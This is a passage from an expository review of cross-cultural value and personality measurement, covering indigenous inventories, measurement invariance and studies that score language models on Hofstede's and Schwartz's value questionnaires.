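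Even so, the dimension has kept changing. *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018) replaces it with "flexibility versus monumentalism", which is based on how much people enhance their self-image, how stable they consider the self to be, and how willing they are to help others. Across 54 countries, this version predicted educational achievement better than long-term orientation did. It may well be more useful, but it retains very little of the Chinese scholars' list.

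### A personality inventory from Chinese novels and proverbs

Fuller tests of the method come from two inventories that measure personality, not values. A trait is a typical way of behaving rather than a goal, so an untidy man may sincerely believe in tidiness. The inventories can therefore show whether building shared categories from local ones works, but they provide only indirect evidence about which values people share.

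Cheung, Leung and colleagues (2001), in *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs*, tested the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, which has 22 personality scales. Psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China had developed it together, drawing its concepts from contemporary novels, proverbs, earlier research and informal surveys in which professionals and members of the public described themselves and others. They tried out items on 1,747 adults, then standardised the inventory on 2,444 people from across China and Hong Kong.

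Six of these covered qualities that imported tests had missed: harmony, *renqing* (the exchange of favours), face, thrift, attitudes to modernisation, and "Ah-Q mentality". The last is self-protective rationalisation, named after a character in a satirical Chinese novel.

The researchers then asked whether the five-factor model already covered these qualities. The model describes people by neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They gave the Chinese inventory and a standard five-factor questionnaire to 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou and analysed the answers together. Six factors fitted best. Four of them combined scales from both questionnaires and corresponded to neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Openness drew only on scales from the five-factor questionnaire, so the Chinese inventory was also incomplete.

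The sixth factor drew only on the Chinese scales. Its loadings included *renqing* at 0.59, harmony at 0.57, face at 0.56 and flexibility at −0.58. The researchers had called a similar factor "Chinese tradition" in the earlier sample but renamed it "interpersonal relatedness". Thrift and modernisation no longer belonged to it, though the team had written both scales for Chinese culture.

In a second study, 372 managers in Guangzhou answered a shorter set of questions. Face, harmony and *renqing* again formed a separate factor, while flexibility fell on the conscientiousness factor, at the opposite end from conscientiousness. The five Western factors together explained only 8% of the variance in *renqing*. But the *renqing* scale had a reliability of only 0.55, so even perfect predictors could explain no more than about 55% of its variance. Allowing for this random error raises the figure to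 0.08 / 0.55, or about 15%, which still leaves most of *renqing* unexplained.

### Testing the factor outside China

Cheung and colleagues then gave an English translation to 273 students in Hawaii. A six-factor model with a separate relatedness factor fitted better than a five-factor model that distributed the four relatedness scales among the Western factors. The six-factor model scored 0.08 on a common index of misfit, where lower is better, and the five-factor model scored 0.095. Neither fit was especially good, and the six-factor model had fitted the Chinese managers slightly better.

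Hawaii was also a fairly easy test, because at least 167 of the students reported Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Filipino or mixed Asian backgrounds. The finding shows that the factor is not unique to people in China, but it is much weaker evidence about people in, for example, Norway.

The extra factor might matter in practice because, when the researchers allowed only five factors in the Hawaiian data, face and *renqing* grouped mainly with neuroticism. A psychologist using only the Western model might therefore interpret a student's concern about face as anxiety. The student may be anxious, but may also be attending to obligations that everyone in the family recognises.

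*兼顾文化共通性与特殊性的人格研究* (2011), a Chinese review of research with the inventory, reports that the second edition exists in six other languages, including Dutch and Romanian. The relatedness factor reappeared among college students from several cultures. The researchers used Procrustes rotation, which turns one group's factors to match another's as closely as possible before measuring how well they agree. This is a reasonable way to test a predicted structure, but it does not show that students elsewhere would have arrived at the same factor on their own.

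### Eleven languages in South Africa

Unlike the Chinese team, which started with one culture and looked for its categories elsewhere, researchers in South Africa started with many cultures. They interviewed about 1,200 speakers of the country's 11 official languages, who gave more than 50,000 descriptions of people they knew. The researchers derived nine broad groups of traits from these descriptions, including "soft-heartedness", "relationship harmony" and "facilitating".

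Black participants described people more by how they treated others and gave more concrete instances. White participants used more abstract terms and said more about personal growth, and Indian participants fell in between. Creating shared categories requires turning "she brings food when a neighbour is ill" into something like "kind". This moves everyone's descriptions towards the style that white participants already preferred, so the comparison was not neutral between the groups even though the interviews were local.

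*The South African Personality Inventory (SAPI)* reports on a questionnaire built from these results. The researchers selected 146 items, checking throughout that each suited the different groups and would translate well. The respondents were 671 Black, 198 Coloured, 104 Indian and 391 white South Africans. ("Coloured" is an official South African category for people of mixed ancestry.) Their answers produced six factors that were equivalent across the four groups, and the same structure appeared in another sample of 409 students.

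Four of the factors closely resemble neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. Two "social-relational" factors take the place of agreeableness, one for qualities that help relationships and one for qualities that damage them. The five Western factors together explained about 41% of the variance in the positive factor (a correlation of 0.64) and about 26% in the negative one (0.51).

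The best evidence for the method is probably that research in China and in South Africa, with different starting materials, recovered most of the Western model and found that it covers relations between people poorly. Neither team could have found this gap by translating a Western questionnaire. It is less clear whether they found the same missing quality. *Renqing* concerns the exchange of favours, while soft-hearted people may expect nothing back. To justify a single shared category, researchers would have to show that people in Guangzhou and Johannesburg apply it to similar cases.

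Researchers later tested versions of the inventory in Tshivenda and Sesotho, two of the languages that had supplied its categories. The six-factor model as a whole fitted very well, but the neuroticism factor was not coherent enough in either language, and the researchers concluded that the two versions were not yet interchangeable. So the finished questions may not work in a language even if its speakers helped to create the categories.

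### Qeirat and the moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, holds that people everywhere base moral judgments on a few intuitive concerns. Its original questionnaire measured care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt based purity partly on the anthropologist Richard Shweder's research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, where people explained many moral rules in terms of pollution and sacred order.

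In *Foundations of Morality in Iran* (2020), Mohammad Atari, Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani examined the theory in Iran through six studies with nearly 2,000 participants. They first checked whether Iranians' answers had the structure the questionnaire predicts, then built an account of moral values from what Iranians themselves considered important. This led them to *qeirat*, a Persian concept of protecting what is one's own. Their scale for measuring it covers female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country.

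*Qeirat* spans several of the five foundations. Defending one's country resembles loyalty, concern about a sister's sexual conduct resembles purity, and protecting a relative from danger resembles care. Someone who knew only a person's scores on those three foundations would not learn that Iranians group these cases together. Similarly, cases of *utang na loob* might fall under tradition, benevolence or conformity.

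In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, using data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies where psychologists do most of their research.) The researchers developed the questionnaire with 3,360 people in five populations, tested it on 3,902 people in 19 populations, and compared it with other measures among 1,410 people in three populations.

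The main change was to split fairness into *equality*, which means giving everyone the same, and *proportionality*, which means rewarding people according to their contribution. The researchers also found that the connections between the foundations, and which foundation was most influential, varied between populations.

*Qeirat* is not among the six foundations in the new questionnaire. The researchers called their way of refining the questionnaire "top-down" because they started from the theory and not from local concepts. The Iranian study supplies a local category, and the revised questionnaire supplies categories that researchers tested in many places, but the derived-etic procedure remains unfinished because nobody connected the two by asking which parts of *qeirat* other societies recognise.

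Such a comparison would need carefully chosen societies. The Urdu word *ghairat* and its Persian counterpart both come from Arabic, which has the closely related word *ghayra*. Similar ideas in Tehran, Cairo and Lahore might therefore reflect centuries of shared religion and literature. Finding a similar idea in a highland community in Peru would be much stronger evidence that the concern arises independently.

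### Face and humility in Schwartz's revision

Schwartz's 2012 revision added face and humility to his circle of values, but both were already in his questionnaire, so this was not a case of a universal scheme taking in local discoveries. One of the original items was "preserving my public image", with "protecting my 'face'" in brackets as an explanation, and another was "humble". Schwartz separated them, like his other narrower values, because the broader ones had mixed different motives and because he wanted to predict attitudes and behaviour more precisely.

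The item on face may still have a local origin. When Schwartz compiled his list, he consulted questionnaires from several parts of the world, including the Chinese Value Survey. If the item came from there, Chinese scholars named a value, Schwartz adopted it as one item among many, and twenty years later he made it a separate value in his theory. But he based that decision on his theory and on patterns in his data. Nobody had first established, separately in several cultures, what people count as losing face, so his version is still closer to an imposed etic that has passed some tests.

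### What factor analysis leaves out

A factor contains only what several items share. For items in standard units, the square of an item's loading is the proportion of its variance that the factor explains. Among the students in Beijing and Guangzhou, face had a loading of 0.56 on interpersonal relatedness, so the factor explained about 31% of the variance in their face scores. Some of the other 69% was random error and some belonged to other factors, but part of it was presumably what distinguishes face from harmony and *renqing*, which is lost when only the factor score is reported.

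Researchers can lose even more information when they write the questions. In Hwang's model, whether *renqing* applies depends on who is asking for a favor, but the Chinese inventory gives each person a single *renqing* score. If the questions don't distinguish between a cousin and a stranger, no later analysis can recover that difference.

Researchers can address this within the procedure by keeping the remainder. Cheung and colleagues did so to some extent, since their inventory still reports face, harmony and *renqing* as separate scales under the broad factor. By contrast, with each revision of the fifth dimension, its developers kept what helped to rank countries or predict national outcomes and removed more of what Chinese scholars had originally put in.

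### Which cultures come first

The result can also depend on where researchers begin. If the first local studies had taken place in Manila, Tokyo and Seoul, a lasting debt for help might have seemed an obvious universal, and researchers would have had to explain its apparent absence in Oslo. They might have recorded the same debt as an Asian peculiarity if they had started in Oslo, Amsterdam and Boston. The overlap of a fixed set of studies is the same in any order, but later researchers look first for what the early studies named and asked about.

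The South African design reduces the problem by starting with many cultures at once. *An Emic-Etic-Emic Research Cycle for Understanding Context in Under-Researched Countries* (Galperin et al., 2022) proposes another remedy for management research, in which researchers begin with local categories, compare them, and then return to local study. The paper presents this as a decolonial approach, meaning one that seeks independence from Western domination of knowledge. Returning to local study could catch failures like the one in Tshivenda, because researchers would ask local people whether the shared category still separates the cases they care about, and would be prepared to change it if not.

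This process is slow. The South African researchers published their interview findings in 2012 and the inventory in 2015, and problems with two of the translations emerged only later. The dimension that Bond's team reported in 1987 was still being revised in 2018. The South African team interviewed roughly 110 people per language. At that rate, covering 50 languages would take about 5,500 interviews before anyone wrote a question for the inventory, and the answers would describe only what speakers thought at the time. Software that extracts values from text could shorten the interview stage if it can find the distinctions people make and not just the words they use.

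## Whether a survey question measures the same value everywhere

To compare how strongly people hold a value, researchers turn it into survey questions, but the same questions can work differently in different places, as the neuroticism items did in Tshivenda. Researchers can check for such differences with tests of measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review which found that very few comparative studies included these tests before comparing countries.

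### Intercepts and loadings

The tests use a fuller version of the equation for factor analysis. If *f* is how strongly a person holds a value, their answer to question *i* is

x_i = ν_i + λ_i f + e_i

The new term, the intercept ν_i, is the expected answer from someone whose *f* is zero, so it reflects how easy the question is to agree with. The earlier version omitted the intercept because it is zero when every answer is in standard units. The loading λ_i is now the number of points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit.

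Random errors (e_i) mostly cancel out in the average of a large group, but a difference in intercepts doesn't. Suppose the word for "traditions" suggests religious ceremonies in one language but also covers table manners in another. Speakers of the second language will find the question easier to agree with, whether or not they are devout, so the question will have a higher intercept in that language.

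Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition of invariance in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Survey questions are invariant if, among people who hold the value equally strongly, knowing someone's group does not help predict their answers. Researchers usually test for three levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement.

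| Level | What must match across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Using the same model in every group |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing averages |

Strictly, the metric level permits comparing slopes. It is often said to permit comparing correlations, but a correlation also depends on how much people within each group differ. Suppose attachment to tradition rises by half a unit per decade of age in two countries, but the loading is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. Answers will rise by 0.4 points per decade in the first country and 0.2 in the second, and a researcher who assumed equal loadings would conclude that age matters twice as much in the first.

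In *Clusters of cultures*, Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016) grouped European countries into four clusters by how people's answers about family and gender roles related to each other. An answer that was egalitarian in one cluster could mean the opposite in another. The paper presents this as a discovery about culture, not merely a flaw in the survey.

To test for metric and scalar invariance, researchers force the loadings, and then the intercepts, to be equal across groups and see how much worse the model fits. A common measure of fit is the CFI, which equals 1 for a perfect fit. By convention, a drop of more than about 0.01 counts as evidence against the equality being tested. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* notes that this cutoff comes from simulations with only two groups, and that some methodologists allow a drop of 0.02 when testing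 loadings across many groups.

### A false gap between two groups

Suppose nurses in Manila and Oslo are equally attached to tradition, with an average *f* of 3 in both cities. The loading is 0.8 in both, but the intercept is 1.8 in Manila and 1.2 in Oslo. The average answers are

Manila: 1.8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2

Oslo: 1.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

The gap of 0.6 points comes entirely from the intercepts. Surveying another ten thousand nurses would only measure this false gap more precisely.

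Suppose the scale has three questions with the same loading. If only one has a higher intercept in Manila, the other two will show no gap, and the mismatch will reveal the problem. But if all three intercepts are 0.6 higher, the answers will look exactly as they would if Manila's nurses were more attached to tradition by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 units. The scale would pass the test for scalar invariance and still produce a false gap, because the test detects only intercept differences that vary across questions.

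People who tend to agree with any survey statement can cause such an even shift. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues cite research that found this habit, called *acquiescence*, to be more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Their remedy requires questions worded in both directions, because a person who agrees both that a pre-school child suffers if the mother works and that a working mother can be just as close to her children is probably agreeing out of habit. Schwartz's method of centring scores on each person's own mean also removes a shift that affects every question equally, but not one that affects only the questions about tradition.

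### Results from 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran these tests on their 49 cultural groups, with a separate model for each of the four broad areas of the circle. They placed humility with self-transcendence, hedonism with openness and face with conservation. The table gives the CFI at each level.

| Area of the circle | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
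| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |
| Self-enhancement, adjusted | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Of the 19 values, all but achievement and the two power values passed at the configural and metric levels, though the CFI, an index of model fit, fell by 0.011 for openness at the metric level, marginally more than the usual limit. The model for the other three values failed at the configural level on another index of fit until the researchers allowed for the similarity between certain questions, such as those about having ambitions and being successful. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe the adjusted model as nearly acceptable at the metric level, which is generous because its CFI fell by 0.021.

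None of the four areas reached scalar invariance. The CFI fell by between 0.068 and 0.122, so a slightly looser cutoff would not have changed this result. Schwartz and Cieciuch had not expected scalar invariance, which they call demanding and rarely established, especially with so many groups.

Equal loadings show that questions about the same value track it to the same degree everywhere. This is narrower than the conclusion they draw from the metric results, that the values have virtually the same meaning in all 49 groups. Because each area had its own model, the tests could easily miss a question that measures values from two areas. For example, Filipinos might agree with a tradition question partly out of benevolence towards their relatives, and the conservation model might not reveal this because it contains no benevolence questions.

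Schwartz and Cieciuch also hold that metric invariance is enough for comparing how groups rank the values. But a ranking depends on average scores, so if the tradition questions are easier to agree with in one country, tradition could rank higher there even if people value it no more than people elsewhere do. The risk is small when two values have very different scores. Across the groups, the median centred score was 0.79 for the caring form of benevolence and −0.72 for tradition, so a shift of 0.6 points would not reverse their order. A shift of a few hundredths of a point could reverse the order of achievement (0.08) and face (0.05).

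Comparisons of averages may still be possible among fewer or more similar countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch mention a study in which ten of the 19 values reached full or partial scalar invariance across most of eight Westernised countries. Partial invariance means that only some questions work the same way everywhere. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of many instruments, reports partial scalar invariance for three of the four broad areas in a shorter Schwartz questionnaire. It finds no support for partial scalar invariance in the main questionnaire on moral foundations and advises against comparing countries' averages on it.

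### Which AI uses this supports

Metric invariance would support some research on what users want. A company could ask people in several countries to complete Schwartz's questionnaire and rate two chatbot replies, one deferential and one blunt. It could then check whether each extra point on conformity increases users' preference for the deferential reply by the same amount in Manila and Warsaw. With metric invariance alone, it couldn't use the same data to say which city is more conformist.

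Ranking countries by their average scores requires scalar invariance, and so does measuring a model's distance from each country. In the earlier example, the nurses in Manila and Oslo hold the value equally strongly, so a chatbot can't be closer to one group than to the other. But if the chatbot's answers averaged 4.1, it would appear to be 0.1 points from Manila and 0.5 from Oslo, and a developer might wrongly report that it leans towards Filipino values.

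Researchers make this kind of comparison on the World Values Survey map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed language models beside 88 countries using ten questions on topics such as trust in others, national pride, the importance of God and the acceptability of abortion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) scored countries and models identically so that any remaining difference would reflect their answers. Identical scoring does not remove differences in intercepts, because these affect the answers themselves.

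Sühr and colleagues apply the same equation to language models and argue that researchers must test for invariance between models and people before interpreting their scores in the same way. A model's distance from the Philippines is therefore meaningful only if the questions work the same way for Filipinos, the other nationalities on the map and the model. The model's position may also be unstable, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing a prompt's tone could move a model as far as the distance between some countries.

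A developer who still wants to compare averages could report how large an intercept difference would overturn the result. The chatbot appears 0.4 points closer to Manila than to Oslo. If Manila's intercept is 0.4 points too high, its corrected average is 3.8, and the chatbot is 0.3 points from Manila and 0.5 from Oslo. If the intercept is 0.6 points too high, the chatbot is equally far from both cities.

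### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart think researchers rely too much on invariance tests. After critics objected in 2016 that the World Values Survey's measures of values were not invariant, Welzel and Inglehart's *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) called for a "paradigm shift from internal convergence toward external linkage". They wanted researchers to judge an index mainly by whether it relates as expected to things outside it, such as how democratic a country is, and less by whether its questions correlate with one another. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that methodologists were discarding indices with strong external links.

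They argue that some indices do not measure a hidden cause of the answers. Researchers often combine education, income and occupation into an index of social status. If education and income are correlated in one country but not in another, researchers do not conclude that the index is meaningless, because its parts define status rather than result from it. Methodologists call such an index *formative*, and call a measure *reflective* if an underlying quality causes the answers. The equation at the start of this section describes a reflective measure.

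Welzel and Inglehart also argue, as Hofstede did, that a pattern between countries can be real even if it doesn't appear between individuals.

A later paper by Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), *Non-Invariance?*, adds an arithmetical argument about scales with fixed end points. For example, a survey might ask two yes-or-no questions, whether divorce is acceptable and whether contraception is. In one country, the same half of the population says yes to both, so the correlation is 1. In another, half accept divorce and 95% accept contraception, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts divorce also accepts contraception. The loadings would differ even if people in both countries understood the questions identically.

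In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that Welzel's team doesn't give enough theoretical reason for treating values as formative. On the arithmetical point, they say that some versions of factor analysis are designed for ordered answer categories. These versions assume that people say "yes" once an underlying leaning passes some threshold, so a lopsided split does not by itself lower the estimated correlation. Their most important objection is that checking an index against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable.

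Suppose people in three countries value independence equally, but those with more schooling find the survey questions about it easier to agree with.

| Country | True average | Years of schooling | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 3.9 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 4.2 |

In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) use simulations and World Values Survey data to argue that an index can correlate perfectly with schooling, as a theory of modernisation would predict, even when countries don't differ in the value at all. They agree with Welzel's team that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead.

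The rejoinder *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) gives a mathematical proof that differences in average scores produce non-invariance on scales with fixed end points. A failed invariance test therefore leaves open whether people understood the questions alike, because translation or acquiescence can also cause a failure.

The study of notions of democracy partly supports Welzel's side. It used World Values Survey data from 60 countries, including questions on whether a democracy essentially involves religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army replacing an incompetent government, and people obeying their rulers. The answers failed even the configural test. This may not matter, because people can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A devout person, for example, can hold the first but not the second. Country averages were also related to other measures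 in sensible ways. Support for religious interpretation of the laws was most closely related to religiosity, and support for army rule to political repression. However, the study finds the same defence unconvincing for the indices that Welzel and Inglehart wanted to protect.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* also favours judging a measure by its correlations with outside variables. It traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, and argues that comparisons between societies usually have a different purpose. Purpose also matters in AI work. In a study of whether richer countries generally place more value on independence, random errors in individual countries' scores tend to weaken the correlation rather than create it, so a strong correlation is useful evidence. But measuring how far a model's values are from Ghana's requires an accurate score for Ghana, which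 a correlation across 60 countries can't guarantee.

### Approximate invariance

Some statisticians have tried to make the tests less strict. *Bayesian approximate invariance* lets loadings and intercepts vary a little between countries. A typical setting assumes a variance of 0.01, so about 95% of the deviations should lie within 0.2 of the average. *Alignment* instead estimates country averages that keep most loadings and intercepts nearly equal and concentrate the differences in a few. Its users often tolerate differences in 20% to 25% of the loadings and intercepts.

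The democracy study used both methods on three questions about free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. The Bayesian method didn't establish approximate invariance, because the model fitted best at the loosest setting, which allowed deviations of about 0.6. With alignment, the intercepts deviated in 37% to 55% of countries, depending on the question. Yet in simulations based on the fitted model, the estimated country averages correlated above 0.98 with the true ones, so the researchers judged the averages approximately comparable. But the simulations assumed that the fitted model was correct and didn't test that assumption. Some countries also changed rank considerably when the researchers replaced simple averages with the aligned ones.

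### Values that nobody asked about

As with factor analysis in general, none of these methods can detect a value that the questionnaire omits. Suppose the nurse's inclination to stay in Manila depends on her attachment to tradition, *f*, and her sense of debt to her aunt, *u*:

inclination to stay = a f + b u + error

If the survey asks only about tradition, and the answers depend only on *f*, its loadings and intercepts can be identical in Manila and Oslo whatever the size of *b*. The debt might determine the nurse's inclination in Manila and barely affect it in Oslo. The invariance test would give the same result, because the data include neither *u* nor that inclination.

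A value that a survey omits can sometimes still affect its results. If a question about tradition reminds people in Manila of their debts, its loading or intercept may differ there, and researchers who want comparable scores may delete it. *Strong-ties and weak-ties rationalities*, a study of four societies, dropped questions that worked differently in at least two of them, including items on filial piety and the Indian concept of dharma. This made the scores easier to compare but may also have removed evidence of what was particular to one society.

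Even full scalar invariance doesn't prove that people understand a question in the same way, so the democracy study also recommends interviews. In *Advancing Comparative Research*, Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026) describe Katharina Meitinger's research on a question about pride in one's country's social security system. The question failed the invariance test, and when Meitinger asked people what they'd had in mind, those in different countries meant different things by "social security system".

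An interviewer in Manila could read nurses the question about following traditions and ask which traditions came to mind. If several mentioned repaying the aunt or uncle who had put them through school, the researchers could write a separate question about such debts and ask it in Oslo too.

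## What value questionnaires reveal about language models

Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. A chatbot can answer hundreds of questions in minutes, and researchers can convert its answers into scores on dimensions that already have country averages. It is less clear whether those scores describe anything lasting about the model.

### Hofstede's survey as a test

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used the 2013 edition of Hofstede's survey to compare six models with the United States and China. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and V3.1). Because Hofstede's scores describe populations, they treated each model as a population. They had it answer the 24 questions 20 times at a high "temperature", which makes answers more random, to imitate the variety among people. They did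 this in English and in Chinese, and told the model that it was an average person, an average American or an average Chinese person.

A formula then turns the average answers into six scores. The one for individualism is

IDV = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + 11.5

Here m04 is the average answer about job security, m01 about time for personal life, m09 about having a job that family and friends respect, and m06 about interesting work. An answer of 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means of hardly any importance, so the individualism score rises when personal time and interesting work matter more than security and respect. A one-point change in any of these averages changes the score by 35 points.

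To find how far a model is from a country, Luther and Brown added up the differences on all six dimensions. The table does this for GPT-5, answering in English with no nationality. (Indulgence, Hofstede's sixth dimension, is how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves.)

| Dimension | GPT-5 | US | Difference | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 22.5 | 40 | 17.5 | 80 | 57.5 |
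| Individualism | 85 | 91 | 6 | 20 | 65 |
| Masculinity | 65.75 | 62 | 3.75 | 66 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 26.25 | 46 | 19.75 | 30 | 3.75 |
| Long-term orientation | 45.25 | 26 | 19.25 | 87 | 41.75 |
| Indulgence | 78.5 | 68 | 10.5 | 24 | 54.5 |
| Total | | | 76.75 | | 222.75 |

Luther and Brown counted a total of up to 90 as strong alignment and up to 120 as soft alignment. When answering in English with no nationality specified, four of the six models aligned strongly with the United States, including both DeepSeek models. Only GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China, with a total of 89.25 when answering in Chinese.

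Switching from English to Chinese reduced the six models' combined distance from China by 15.2%. Keeping the prompt in English and adding "You are an average person from China" reduced it by 29.8%, but the models were still 158 points from China on average. Such instructions could also fail completely. DeepSeek-V3, answering in Chinese as an average person from China, was closer to the United States (63.25) than any of the other 35 combinations of model, language and nationality.

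### What the distances measure

These results are weaker evidence of American values than they seem. A model that scored 50 on every dimension would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China, so it would count as softly aligned with the United States even though it favored neither end of any dimension. Four of the nine soft alignments with the United States had distances greater than 109. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models do sometimes give middling answers, with scores for every country close together and near the middle of almost every dimension. The strong alignments are harder to dismiss because their distances are well below 109.

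Luther and Brown chose the constants in the formulas to centre the models' own scores, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models and prompts are in the study. Adding the same constant to every model's score doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it can change which country each one appears to resemble. For example, if the constant for long-term orientation were 20 points higher, GPT-5 would be closer to China than to the United States on that dimension.

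For a second paper, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown gave the survey to eight models, 50 times for each nationality, and calculated new constants. GPT-4.1 was 107.79 points from the United States, compared with 155 in the first paper. They also found that answers to 10 of the 24 questions hardly varied between models and nationalities, so most of the difference on each dimension came from one or two questions. Telling the models that they were French moved them further from France overall and left all eight closer to the United States.

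The wording of the questions is also a problem. To get the models to answer, Luther and Brown changed questions such as "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". GPT-5 therefore had to judge whether the average person is happy or proud of their country. A model could answer that most people put job security first and still encourage the Filipino nurse to take a risk on Dublin.

### Dilemmas and free answers

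*CDEval* (2023) keeps Hofstede's six dimensions but replaces the survey questions with short dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two acceptable options, one for each end of a dimension, and a model's score is the proportion of its choices at one end. For the nurse, "take the job" might count as individualist and "stay near your aunt" as collectivist. A model that chose the individualist option in 14 of 20 such dilemmas would score 0.7.

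This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the categories are the same. The nurse could go to Dublin and pay for a cousin's schooling to honour the debt, but neither option allows for that. Forcing a choice may also create a preference. *CDEval* checked six of GPT-4's free-form answers and found that five favoured neither side.

*LLM-GLOBE* (2024) lets models answer in their own words. It takes its nine dimensions from GLOBE, a large survey of managers in many countries. Each dimension has 100 prompts, 10 written by people and the rest generated by software. A jury of language models rates the answers, and its ratings agreed well with human ones. American and Chinese models both differed significantly from their home country's managers on most dimensions. A model could discuss in detail what the nurse owes her aunt, but the jury would still convert the answer into a rating for something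 like collectivism.

By contrast, one study found that two American and two Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked the models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which the study counted as greater acceptance of unequal power.

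For this comparison, however, Negru and colleagues used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. This selection can show the direction of a difference but exaggerates its size. The study is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's models being mostly "American" on Hofstede's survey, if models from the two countries agree on most questions and differ in a predictable direction on the rest. The same four models had also labeled the statements by the dimensions they measured, although people checked a sample of these labels.

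### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results depend on how researchers ask the questions. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions from surveys of people in 15 countries. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the options could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model's answers matched a different culture.

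Next, in a less direct test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs, such as one individualist and one collectivist version, and the models chose between the candidates. Small changes to the task altered the results on many of Hofstede's six dimensions.

| Change to the task | Dimensions with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters instead of rating each separately | 3 |
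| Using a scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 |
| Acting as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 |

Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a career coach and a hiring manager want different things from a letter. But adding a point to the response scale probably shouldn't change which values a model prefers.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions could represent all six. They had the models answer his survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of human scores, so this is a limitation of Hofstede's dimensions, not of language models. Hofstede separated the dimensions because countries could score high on one and low on another.

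Finally, the researchers told the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. This fell to 1.94 times after the researchers optimised the prompt. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing single choices with summaries of whole countries. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.50 on a question with four options, the closest option to the first country's average is 0.33. That is 0.12 away, more than twice the 0.05 between the countries. An individual citizen choosing from the same options would also be at least 0.12 from that country's average.

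Khan and colleagues' last experiment re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again showed unequal preferences when it had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when it could. They concluded that the question format largely produces such preferences. The neutral answer isn't necessarily more revealing, though, because a model may have learned to give it whenever a question is sensitive. A developer would want to know both results, since users sometimes force a choice too.

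### Ratings, choices and advice from the same model

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of answer from the same model. They presented 5,144 situations to 35 versions of openly available models and asked each to rate possible responses one at a time, choose between them, and write a free-form answer about what someone should do. Each model also completed Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire, which *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) had used to compare Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

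The researchers ranked Schwartz's ten values twice for each model, once by its questionnaire answers and once by the values that software detected in its free answers. Across the 14 models with usable data, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.0367, or practically zero. Knowing that a model ranked tradition first on the questionnaire would not help predict whether its advice to the nurse stressed tradition.

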